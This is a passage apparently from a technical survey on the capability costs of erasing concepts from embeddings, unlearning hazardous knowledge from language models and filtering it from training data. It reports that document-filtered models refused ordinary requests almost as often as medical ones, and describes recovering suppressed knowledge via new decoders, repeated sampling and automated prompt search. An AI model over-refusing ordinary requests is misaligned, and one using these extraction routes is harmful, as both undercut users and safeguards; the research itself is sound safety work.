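An engineer who knows the task can also accept a larger movement to protect performance on it. SPLINCE equalises the group means, as LEACE does, but also preserves the covariance between the vectors and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) writes SPLINCE as the LEACE problem with one extra constraint, which can increase the distance the vectors move but not reduce it. If the two methods delete the same directions, the constraint adds no information,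 because a linear classifier refitted without any penalty on its weights could undo the difference between them. The constraint benefits classifiers and model layers that nobody retrains.

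## Measured costs of erasing attributes from embeddings

The bounds give the smallest possible capability loss from erasure. Researchers measure the actual loss by erasing an attribute from real embeddings and testing what the edited vectors still predict.

### Guardedness and trade-off curves

An edited representation is linearly guarded if no linear probe can predict the concept from it better than a constant guess. LEACE provides this protection. A representation is nonlinearly guarded if no probe of any kind can beat a constant guess, which means zero leakage.

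Linear guardedness can fail even when everyone who receives the vectors uses linear models. *Linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with two classes cannot recover the concept, but one with more classes sometimes can. Suppose one group sits at 0 on a line and the other at −1 or 1, equally often. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe learns nothing. A three-class linear classifier can still put −1, 0 and 1 in separate classes, and its predictions then reveal each point's group. An occupation classifier for *Bias in Bios* has twenty-eight classes, so the two-class result does not cover it.

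The trade-off curves of Akbari and colleagues plot task accuracy against leakage after each round of erasure. Leakage is the highest accuracy among ten probes trained to predict the concept: three small neural networks and seven support vector machines, which can learn curved boundaries. Each curve starts with the unedited vectors and ends where leakage falls to chance, the accuracy of always guessing the more common group.

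In *Bias in Bios*, the concept is gender, the task is predicting profession, and chance accuracy for gender is 53.7%. Before any editing, a probe predicts gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the scrubbed text, so these biographies probably still contain names and pronouns. The DIAL datasets are tweets labelled by race, though the label actually records dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. The task in DIAL-Sentiment is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and chance accuracy for race is 63.1%. The task in DIAL-Mention is to tell whether a tweet mentions another user, and chance accuracy for race is 50%.

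### Obliviator

To remove nonlinear traces of a concept, a method has to detect them. Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Ordinary covariance finds only linear links between Z and A. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of Z and functions of A, and with a suitable family of functions it is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. A simple estimate from n examples is

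HSIC ≈ trace(KHLH) / n².

K is a table of how similar each pair of vectors is. L has a 1 for each pair with the same concept value and a 0 for every other pair. H subtracts the averages.

Whether HSIC detects a link depends on how similarity is measured, as shown by the square of four points on which linear probes failed. If similarity is the dot product, each point scores 2 with itself, −2 with the other member of its group and 0 with each of the other two points. The scores within each group cancel, so HSIC is 0. If similarity is instead exp(−distance²/4), the corresponding scores are 1, 0.14 and 0.37, and HSIC is 0.05, so it detects the link between a point's position and its group.

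Obliviator alternates between two steps. First, it trains a small network, the encoder, to reduce the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping HSIC high with the original vectors and the previous round's vectors. If the engineer knows the task, a further term also keeps HSIC high with the task labels. Second, Obliviator searches the smooth functions of the encoder's output that don't correlate with the concept for those that correlate strongly with the information to be preserved. The values of those functions become the input to the next round.

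Obliviator produces a complete set of edited vectors after every round, so the researchers can measure what else is lost as more of an attribute is erased. When they trained a single encoder without the rounds, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender was gone. Even the full method is slow to remove the last traces. On vectors from an unmodified BERT, it took 22 seconds to bring gender accuracy down to 70%, but 324 seconds to get from 60% to chance.

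The older methods in the comparison removed less of the attribute. On frozen BERT vectors, the best of them left it predictable at 8 points above chance on *Bias in Bios*, 9 on DIAL-Sentiment and 12 on DIAL-Mention. When the researchers first fine-tuned BERT on the task, the gaps were 14, 13 and 12 points.

Obliviator's erasure reduced task accuracy less on fine-tuned vectors, because fine-tuning makes the task a prominent part of them. At one level of erasure, a probe recognised gender about 60% of the time while profession accuracy was still around 85%. The best figures for frozen vectors come from a later rerun by Simai and colleagues. When gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was 61% if Obliviator had the profession labels and 56% if it didn't, compared with 80.5% for unedited vectors.

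Labels helped more on DIAL-Mention than on *Bias in Bios*. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the distinction between twenty-eight professions takes up a large part of the original vectors, so a method designed to preserve those vectors will keep much of it even without labels. The yes-or-no distinction in DIAL-Mention is a weaker signal and easier to lose. For a company that sells general-purpose vectors, the relevant measure is the capability loss without labels.

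### MANCE

Obliviator's output can have a different number of coordinates from its input, in which case an engineer can't put the edited vectors back into the model. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) keep the original coordinates and restrict where the vectors may move. They assume that vectors computed from natural inputs fill only a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold. In one dataset, they estimated that this region has 34 to 53 dimensions, while the full spaces have hundreds or thousands. Moving a vector out of the region could damage information that nobody thought to test.

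For each vector, MANCE finds the nearest unedited vectors and computes the main directions in which they vary. It trains a neural probe for the concept and finds the small movement that would change the probe's output fastest. It then keeps only the part of that movement along the local directions and limits the step to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. The method runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most.

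Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used text, with 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and three concepts: gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and safety. The other 80 used images of faces. They limited how much accuracy each method could lose on other tasks, and reported the lowest leakage it reached within that limit.

With a budget of three points, MANCE++ left the concept probe at chance on average in the text settings, compared with 4.0 points above chance for Obliviator and 18.6 for LEACE. The MANCE++ average excludes two settings where it exceeded the budget. The tables are inconsistent about how often Obliviator stayed within it. Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to erase. With a budget of five points of profession accuracy, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models, losing an average of 1.4 points, while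 Obliviator reached chance on none. A version that took steps of similar size in any direction left 6 to 10 points of leakage, which supports staying near natural vectors.

In the image tests, how well erasure preserved other tasks depended on how strongly those tasks correlated with the erased concept. MANCE++ stayed within a one-point budget for 39 of 40 concepts when the tasks were the five least correlated facial attributes, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated. Some of those failures may be unavoidable. Being male and wearing lipstick, for example, have a correlation of about 0.8 in size. If men and lipstick wearers each make up about half of the images, either attribute predicts the other about 90% of the time, and perfectly erasing one would force an error rate of about 40% in classifying the other, whatever the method.

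### Lower costs without task labels

The conditional autoencoder of Simai and colleagues uses HSIC only to remove the concept and relies on its decoder to preserve everything else. They argue that HSIC is a poor measure of how much information an edit keeps. Shrinking all the edited vectors towards zero destroys no information, yet it drives their HSIC with the original vectors towards zero. Obliviator avoids this case by rescaling its vectors, but HSIC still isn't equivalent to the amount of information kept.

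The table gives profession accuracy on *Bias in Bios* at similar levels of gender leakage. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession, unedited | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | not reported | 70% | 56–65% |
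| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63% | 83.4% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder uses no profession labels, yet it does better than the version of Obliviator that uses them. On DIAL-Mention it matches Obliviator with labels, and on DIAL-Sentiment it keeps more accuracy when leakage is low. Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs for every method, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

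These numbers only partly support another of Akbari and colleagues' findings, that erasure reduces performance less in more capable models. They reported better curves for LLaMA and DeepSeek than for BERT, and only a mild loss on DeepSeek when Obliviator had the profession labels. In the rerun, Obliviator's best result on DeepSeek was higher than on BERT, but still about 15 points below the unedited vectors. The autoencoder lost about 6.5 points on BERT and 8.5 on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's accuracy was higher after erasure mainly because it was higher before erasure.

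### How much of the cost was avoidable

Erasing gender from frozen BERT vectors now lowers measured profession accuracy much less than it once did. FaRM and KRaM lost 25 points or more in Saillenfest's tests. Without profession labels, Obliviator lost about 24 points and the autoencoder about 6.5 at the same gender accuracy. If the two sets of vectors really leak the same amount of gender information, at least 18 of the 24 points Obliviator lost were due to its method.

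Some of the performance loss measured in older work may also have come from erasing too much. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduced LEOPARD, a method that lets the engineer choose how many dimensions the edited vectors keep. On *Bias in Bios*, cutting the number of dimensions below a certain threshold removed little more information about gender but greatly reduced profession accuracy. A method tested only at the end of its erasure process could be well past that threshold.

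In theory, very little of the capability loss is necessary. Women make up 46.3% of the data, so gender has an entropy of 0.996 bits. A probe predicts gender from the vectors with 99.4% accuracy, so by Fano's inequality the vectors contain at least 0.94 bits of information about gender. Perfect erasure therefore needs to remove only between 0.94 and 1 bit.

How much of this falls on profession depends on how much the mix of occupations differs between men and women. Akbari and colleagues don't give the share of women in each occupation, but they do report that a classifier's predictions on unedited BERT vectors differ between the genders by an average of 0.0204 per occupation. If that average weights all 28 occupations equally, the total variation distance between the predictions for men and for women is 28 × 0.0204 / 2, or 0.29. If we use this as a rough substitute for the distance between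 the true occupations, the base-rate bound implies that a classifier using perfectly erased vectors must get at least 13% of the biographies wrong. The classifier on unedited vectors already gets 19.5% wrong, so the bound doesn't require any additional mistakes.

In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues varied the link between the concept and the task. They used tweet vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and changed the mix of dialects within each sentiment. In the 80% condition, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy as Obliviator, run without sentiment labels, lowered the race probe's accuracy.

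| Skew | Unedited | Race probe at 75% | Race probe at 65% | Race probe at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

When race and sentiment were unrelated, erasure lowered accuracy by less than one point, as the theory predicts. The loss rose with the skew, to 14.6 points, but the base-rate bound explains only part of that rise. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, perfect erasure at 80% skew still allows 70% accuracy on data with the same skew, and Obliviator scored 12 points below that. Akbari and colleagues attribute the gap to the skewed sample, which gives the method a biased estimate of how race and the vectors are related. Fitting an eraser to unrepresentative data may therefore reduce accuracy because of a correlation that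 barely exists where the vectors will be used.

### What a probe at chance can miss

Each of these costs was measured at a particular level of leakage, but the actual leakage may be higher because a probe can only set a minimum. When Akbari and colleagues tried a single deep encoder, their neural probes predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The neural probes caught up once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been there and the networks had failed to learn it.

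The MANCE results contain a similar case. On vectors from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the gender probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the rate for always guessing the more common gender. After two further directions were deleted, it scored 60.6%. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, by the data processing inequality, so the probe must have failed to detect some that remained after LEACE. Avitan and colleagues rely on one small network, stop its training early, and pick the round in which it scores closest to chance. Each of these choices makes a low score more likely. Their average loss of 1.4 points on profession is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that erasure does little damage, and it isn't directly comparable with the autoencoder's 6.5 points.

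Simai and colleagues used reversible edits, which destroy no information, to demonstrate the problem. One older method shifts and stretches the vectors for toxic prompts to resemble those for harmless ones. After this edit, a new probe detected toxicity 71.3% of the time. When the researchers undid the edit with its exact inverse, a new probe scored 84.9%. The lower score therefore reflected only how hard the edited vectors were to read.

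Their own method also leaves some information behind. On DIAL-Mention, where chance is about 50%, a neural probe identified race correctly 52.9% of the time after erasure, but a simple classifier based on the nearest examples reached 57.3%. They also tested for independence without a probe, by checking whether the HSIC between vectors and race was larger than with shuffled labels. They found no link in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets, but found one in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000, where about one false positive would be expected by chance.

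When groups are unequal in size, even a perfect probe's accuracy can fail to show leakage. In DIAL-Sentiment, about 63% of the tweets are in Standard American English. Suppose the edited vectors identified 26% of the tweets as Standard American English with certainty, and the other 74% were evenly split between the dialects, with nothing in their vectors to tell them apart. A perfect probe would be right 63% of the time, the same as always guessing Standard American English, but the vectors would still leak 0.21 bits about dialect, which log-loss would detect.

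Obliviator's fairness results raise the same doubt about *Bias in Bios*. If erasure had removed all gender information, the predicted professions would have the same distribution for men and women. After erasure from BERT, the average difference per occupation was still 0.0147. Under the same equal-weight reading as before, that is a total variation distance of 0.21, which is enough to guess gender from the predicted profession alone with 60% accuracy in a balanced sample.

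Removing the information that the probes miss would probably lower accuracy further. In one set of runs on BERT, Simai and colleagues trained the autoencoder for 500 rounds instead of 200. Gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% and profession accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3%. Profession accuracy therefore fell by about 0.7 points for each point drop in gender accuracy. Nobody has measured whether that rate holds down to zero leakage.

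## Measured costs of unlearning in language models

Erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered accuracy in predicting occupations by several points. Unlearning is meant to remove a whole hazardous subject from a language model, which should be harder, yet papers often report a loss of only one or two points on a general exam. Interpreting these figures requires an exact definition of the loss and evidence about whether the knowledge is gone.

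### Two definitions of the alignment tax

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as the drop in a general evaluation score Φ:

tax = Φ(original model) − Φ(safer model).

This is easy to calculate, but the formula doesn't include how much safer the model has become.

Canale's definition of the tax, mentioned earlier as the capability lost in reaching a fixed safety target, does take this into account. A target consists of a test and the highest failure rate allowed on it. For unlearning, it might be at most 30% accuracy on a set of hazardous questions. The loss can be measured as a drop on a fixed set of benchmarks or as the equivalent in training compute, using the model family's capability curve. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, losing 2 points is like training with 21% less compute, but if it adds only 5 points, the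 same loss is like training with 60% less. The tax can be negative, because safety training sometimes improves capabilities. The paper's experiments measure how much training a target requires, not this tax.

We can compare methods fairly only by using the definition with a fixed target. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports results for several methods of unlearning hazardous computer security from Zephyr 7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The original model answered 44.0% of the hazardous questions correctly, and guessing would score 25%. A method called GradDiff reduced the model's score to 26.2%, but also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by 9.5 points. Another method, PDU, lowered the MMLU score by only 0.9 points, but the model still answered 36.6% of the hazardous questions correctly.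 PDU is therefore far better by the simple definition, but would have failed if the target were 30%.

Dividing the loss in general ability by the gain in safety doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing methods. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a ratio for refusal training. Training all of a Mistral model's attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) reduced general ability by 0.41 points for each point of safety gained. Training only a selected quarter of the heads reduced it by 0.19 points. However, the first method reached a safety score of 73% and the second only 65%. If the last eight points of safety reduce ability the most, the second method might lose its advantage by the time it reached 73%.

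### RMU and the first WMDP results

In 2024, Li and colleagues replaced CUT with a similar method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on the vectors at one chosen layer. Let X be the original model's vector for a token and Z the updated model's vector for the same token. RMU minimises L_forget + αL_retain, where

L_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖Z − c·u‖²

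L_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖Z − X‖².

The vector u is a random direction fixed throughout training, and c sets the target distance along u for the forget vectors. Li and colleagues found that later layers process unusually long vectors poorly. The retain term, weighted by α, keeps other vectors near their original positions. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

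Li and colleagues took the forget text from biology papers and GitHub documents, and the retain text from Wikipedia articles. The table gives percent accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

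The three older methods tested on Zephyr lowered its MMLU score by 7 to 17 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge, so the newer method was a large improvement.

The overall MMLU score does not show which subjects lost accuracy. On Zephyr, accuracy held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security. If these last two subjects each lost 25 points and the other 55 lost nothing, an average that counted every subject equally would fall by only 0.9 points, which is almost the whole loss in the table's first row.

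The choice of retain text helps explain the pattern, because general Wikipedia articles give RMU little indication of which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on biology and computer security, but RMU worked better with text unlike the forget set, since related text could teach the model the same knowledge again. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capabilities.

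### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing a representation without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, take a different approach, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory or ELM, uses the model's own sense of what an expert would write. For each forget text, they compute the probability of the next token with no prefix, with a prefix attributing the text to an expert, and with one attributing it to a novice. They then train the model towards

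P_new(token) ∝ P(token) · [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η,

where η sets the strength. Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 60% and a vague word 40%. With the expert prefix the probabilities are 80% and 20%, and with the novice prefix 20% and 80%. If η = 1, the new target gives the technical term about 9%. A retain term keeps the model's predictions on other text unchanged, and small models also need extra training to keep their writing fluent.

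Gandikota and colleagues also ran RMU on some of the same models.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 64.4 → 30.5 | 58.5 → 57.5 | 1.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | ELM | 64.4 → 29.7 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 71.2 → 49.4 | 62.1 → 40.1 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 71.2 → 33.3 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 71.3 → 46.2 | 63.7 → 56.5 | 7.2 |
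| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 71.3 → 32.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | ELM | 82.7 → 32.7 | 80.8 → 78.8 | 2.0 |

RMU reduced Zephyr's capabilities only slightly, but it lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 22 points, and the model still answered about half of the biology questions correctly. RMU's creators might have found better settings for Llama. The difference may also depend on how closely hazardous and harmless subjects are entangled inside each model.

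A third method, RepNoise, can be compared with ELM at roughly the same level of unlearning. On Zephyr, both methods reduced biology accuracy to 29.7%, but RepNoise lowered MMLU by 5.2 points, compared with 1.9 for ELM. RepNoise also removed less of the computer security knowledge.

MMLU only requires the model to choose among four letters, so it doesn't measure damage to the model's writing. When prompted about the erased subjects, Zephyr produced text with a perplexity of 24.8 after RMU, compared with 6.0 before unlearning and 10.9 after ELM, as measured by a separate language model. A user who asks a harmless question that resembles a hazardous one might therefore get gibberish.

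Newer methods have not clearly improved on RMU for Zephyr. In Tang and Khanna's results on computer security, RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1.0 points and left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 28.2%. Of the ten alternatives, those that removed about as much hazardous knowledge lowered MMLU by at least 5.1 points. The RMU figures come from the model its creators released, which had also unlearned biology. All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than today's best.

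Capability losses can also build up when a provider unlearns repeatedly. Tang and Khanna made four requests in a row to remove news articles from a Llama 2 model. With a method called SimNPO, the score on retained news fell from 47.5% after the first request to 29.8% after the fourth. When they added their own method, CLReg, it fell only from 42.3% to 41.0%. But SimNPO's score for forgetting rose from 0.56 to 1.00 over the same requests, while CLReg's fell from 0.84 to 0.60, so CLReg preserved more of the retained news partly because it removed less.

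### How noise can hide or invent a tax

A loss of one or two points could be partly due to chance. In a separate experiment, Tang and Khanna unlearned facts about fictional authors from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, once with SimNPO alone and once with SimNPO plus CLReg, which pushes the vectors for text to be forgotten away from those for text to be retained. They compared the two resulting models on 13 metrics from eight general benchmarks. Eight metrics were higher with CLReg and five were lower. For the eleven metrics with standard errors, every difference was within 1.2 standard errors of zero. The other two metrics were lower by about half a point and one point.

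There is no evidence that adding CLReg harmed general ability. Both models had undergone unlearning, so the comparison can't show whether unlearning itself reduced general ability.

It does show how large a loss must be for tests like these to detect it. With the usual 5% significance test, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives the size of that loss in percentage points for six of the benchmarks.

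| Benchmark | Measured change | Standard error | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | +0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −2.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −3.7 | 5.5 | 15.3 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its 3.7-point drop amounts to six problems. If unlearning removed a tenth of a model's programming ability, this test would probably not detect it. Averaging one metric from each of the eight benchmarks lowers the smallest detectable loss to about 2.8 points, which is still larger than most of the losses reported for ELM.

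If the standard error for Zephyr is also about 0.6 points, its one-point MMLU loss after RMU is consistent with a true loss of zero to about two points.

Comparing the two models' answers question by question could give a more precise estimate from the same test. The standard errors above match a calculation that treats the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions, although both models were tested on the same ones. If the HumanEval results differed only in that the second model failed 13 problems the first had solved and solved 7 the first had failed, the standard error would be 2.7 points instead of 5.5. Neither calculation covers variation between training runs, and measuring that requires repeating the whole experiment.

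Noise can also make unlearning appear to impose a tax when it doesn't. If unlearning changes nothing and a researcher checks 13 independent metrics, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss, the chance that at least one does is 28%. Someone who reported only HumanEval from the table could claim a tax of 3.7 points. The ratio that Cai and colleagues use is biased toward showing a loss because they count apparent gains as zero. If the true loss is zero and the measured loss is normally distributed around it, this produces an average loss of 0.4 standard errors. Canale's signed tax avoids this bias by keeping negative values.

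### Suppression without removal

Even a precise measurement of the loss in general capability doesn't show whether the model still has the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) analyse how an unlearned model could retain a sensitive answer without revealing it. The model's decoder, a matrix, turns its final internal vector into a score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Moving the vector one unit in a given direction therefore barely changes the probabilities if it changes every score by almost the same amount.

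Now let m(A) be the average position of Z along v for a given answer, τ² the variance of the noise around that position, and C the text the model has read so far. The researchers derive two bounds, in nats:

I(Z;A) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(m(A)) / τ²)

I(T;A|C) ≤ ε² · Var(m(A)).

N is the entropy power, which equals the variance when m(A) is normally distributed. If that variance is 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the vector contains at least one bit of information about the answer, while the output carries at most 0.0004 bits. Changing the decoder can reduce ε without affecting the information in Z.

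The theorem's assumptions don't quite fit a language model, because they require the noise to be independent of C, but C determines Z. Once C is fixed, the output has no further connection with A, so the second quantity is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. The first bound is also zero when A has finitely many values, because N is then zero. A simpler example shows the main point without the theorem. If Z has two unrelated coordinates, the first storing A, and W ignores the first, then the output reveals nothing about A, but anyone who can read Z can recover it.

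Unlearning can suppress knowledge without removing it, and experiments suggest that this is common. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new decoder at each layer of several unlearned models, using 80% of the forget questions, and tested it on the other 20%. These decoders had to write out the answer, whereas the linear probes that Li and colleagues used chose among four options.

The tested models had unlearned fictional authors, news articles or the WMDP biology material. For nearly all the unlearning methods, new decoders recovered more of the answers from the models' internal vectors than the outputs revealed. When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, a model unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. On WMDP biology, three methods scored near zero at the output, yet the decoders recovered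 substantial hazardous content. RMU had resisted linear probes at every layer, but it leaked heavily when tested with the decoders.

A decoder trained on some questions about an author may learn facts that help it answer the rest, so part of the recovery might not come from the model's memory. Running the same test on a model that never saw the material would show how large that part is. But as noted earlier, unlearned knowledge often returns after brief further training, which also suggests that it remains in the model.

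A model may lose almost no capability after unlearning because the method hid the knowledge without removing it. The bounds on task performance under perfect erasure apply only when the concept can no longer be recovered from the representation. If a model's vectors still contain the hazardous subject, a one-point loss on MMLU is not evidence that removing the subject would cause an equally small loss.

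Reducing the hidden information does not always increase the measured capability loss. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a method called PARS that trains against its own decoders, making the answers harder to read from the vectors. In the news test, the original model scored 55.2% on retained knowledge. PARS lowered the score by 13.5 points to 41.7%, while the five other methods left it between 40.3% and 42.6%. PARS resisted attempts to recover the news better than the others without any clear extra loss, but further training still brought some of it back. Because PARS suppressed the news without completely removing it, the capability loss from complete removal remains unknown.

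### When suppression may be enough

Many users send text to a company's server and receive text back, sometimes with token probabilities, but never see the model's internal vectors. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation. If customers can fine-tune the model through the company's service, the company can apply unlearning afterwards, before the model answers anyone. Knowledge that remains in the model does less harm if nobody outside the company can reach it.

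Li and colleagues tested this with an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers. The search soon succeeded against the original Yi 34B, but after RMU, more than seven hours of searching produced only gibberish. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they tried only one biology question and one computer security question.

Repeated sampling is a more serious challenge because it needs no access to the weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how often a model's answer to a question about the fictional authors implied the correct answer. Single answers did so 17.4% of the time after RMU, compared with 26.7% for the original model. When they scored the most revealing of 64 random answers, the rate rose to 96.7% after RMU, compared with 84.3% for the original model and 73.7% after PARS. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, and a person looking for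 dangerous instructions wouldn't necessarily know which of the 64 was right. Still, a low score on single answers can't show that suppression is reliable, even against users who see only text.

A company that controls access to its model can also limit which users lose capabilities. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. The damage to related subjects then matters less, although the company must verify who its customers are and what they intend to do.

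These unlearning methods don't work once a model's weights are public. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address people retraining an open model to restore what was removed. For open models, the main alternative is to keep the subject out of the original training text.

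## Measured costs of keeping knowledge out during training

If a model never learns a subject, later training can't uncover hidden knowledge of it. But measuring what else the model loses requires training models from scratch on data with and without the subject. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models and judge them by how well they predict text.

### Reading a cost from a loss curve

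Suppose a filtered model's loss on biology papers is 0.19 nats higher than an ordinary model's. A developer can't tell from that number alone whether the damage is serious, so loss-matched compute converts it into a slowdown in learning.

Suppose ordinary models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses on biology of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18. These points lie on a straight line on a log-log plot. A filtered model trained with 100 units has a loss of 3.37, which corresponds to about 32 units on that line, so the filter has slowed the learning of biology about threefold (100/32). If the same model has a loss of 4.00 on medicine, and medicine follows the same line, the slowdown there is a hundredfold.

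The conversion puts different subjects on a common scale. In this example, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%. On a subject where it cuts the loss by 21%, the same proportional rise in loss would mean only a 1.8-fold slowdown, because an ordinary model needs less extra compute to make up the difference. The measure can also detect reductions in capability that exams miss. A 6% compute penalty raises the loss in the example by about 0.3%, which a multiple-choice test with a few thousand questions would almost certainly not detect.

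### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford used this measure to compare ways of removing medicine while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, then measured the loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers from other fields. They defined medicine broadly, including virology, immunology, neurology and human physiology, but not biochemistry or genetics without a medical use.

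Three kinds of filter were tested. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Token masking keeps the documents and lets the model read the medical tokens as context, but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in them were medical. If the flagged documents were of average length, filtering them out removed non-medical text amounting to about 9% of the training data. It also missed many documents with medical tokens, since about 77% of all documents contained at least one.

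For the largest models, token removal slowed the learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The 7,000-fold figure is probably less precise. Compute usually grows with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the largest model used roughly 900 times as much as the smallest. Estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown would then require extrapolating the ordinary models' curve to less compute than the smallest of them used.

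The relevant cost here is the slowdown on biology, which Rathi and Radford plot for each model size but give no figure for in their text. They also compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at different thresholds, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss on medicine, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering. Stricter thresholds raised the loss on everything, including subjects far from medicine.

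The largest models also took multiple-choice exams after some training in the format. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions with either kind of filter. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. These results are encouraging, but models of this size are only just capable enough for such exams. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models scored too poorly to show whether filtering had any effect, and filtering can't lower a model's biology score much if the model has learned little biology.

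Document filtering had another cost when the models were trained to refuse medical questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Models trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. Rathi and Radford suggest that these models learn to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy when medical tokens have been hidden throughout training.

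### Filtering biology from a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models nearly four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest and filtered the training data in two stages. The first stage checked each document against a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the whole text was hazardous. The term check took little compute, and more than 90% of documents needed no further review. Running the classifier on the rest took about 0.83% of the compute used to train a model.

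The researchers trained one model with a strong filter and another with a weaker one. In the main phase of training, both filters used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The filters differed in a shorter final phase, which used more instructional and specialised text. In that phase, the strong filter again removed every document the word list flagged, 9.36% of the total, while the weaker filter also used the classifier and removed only 4.96%.

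O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability, measured as the average score on four benchmarks. Several design choices helped limit the loss. The researchers trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, 550 billion, by repeating a little of the text that remained after filtering. With the weaker filter, they replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. They also trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, which is far from expert level. An average over general benchmarks could also miss damage to a narrow subject such as virology, as MMLU did for unlearning.

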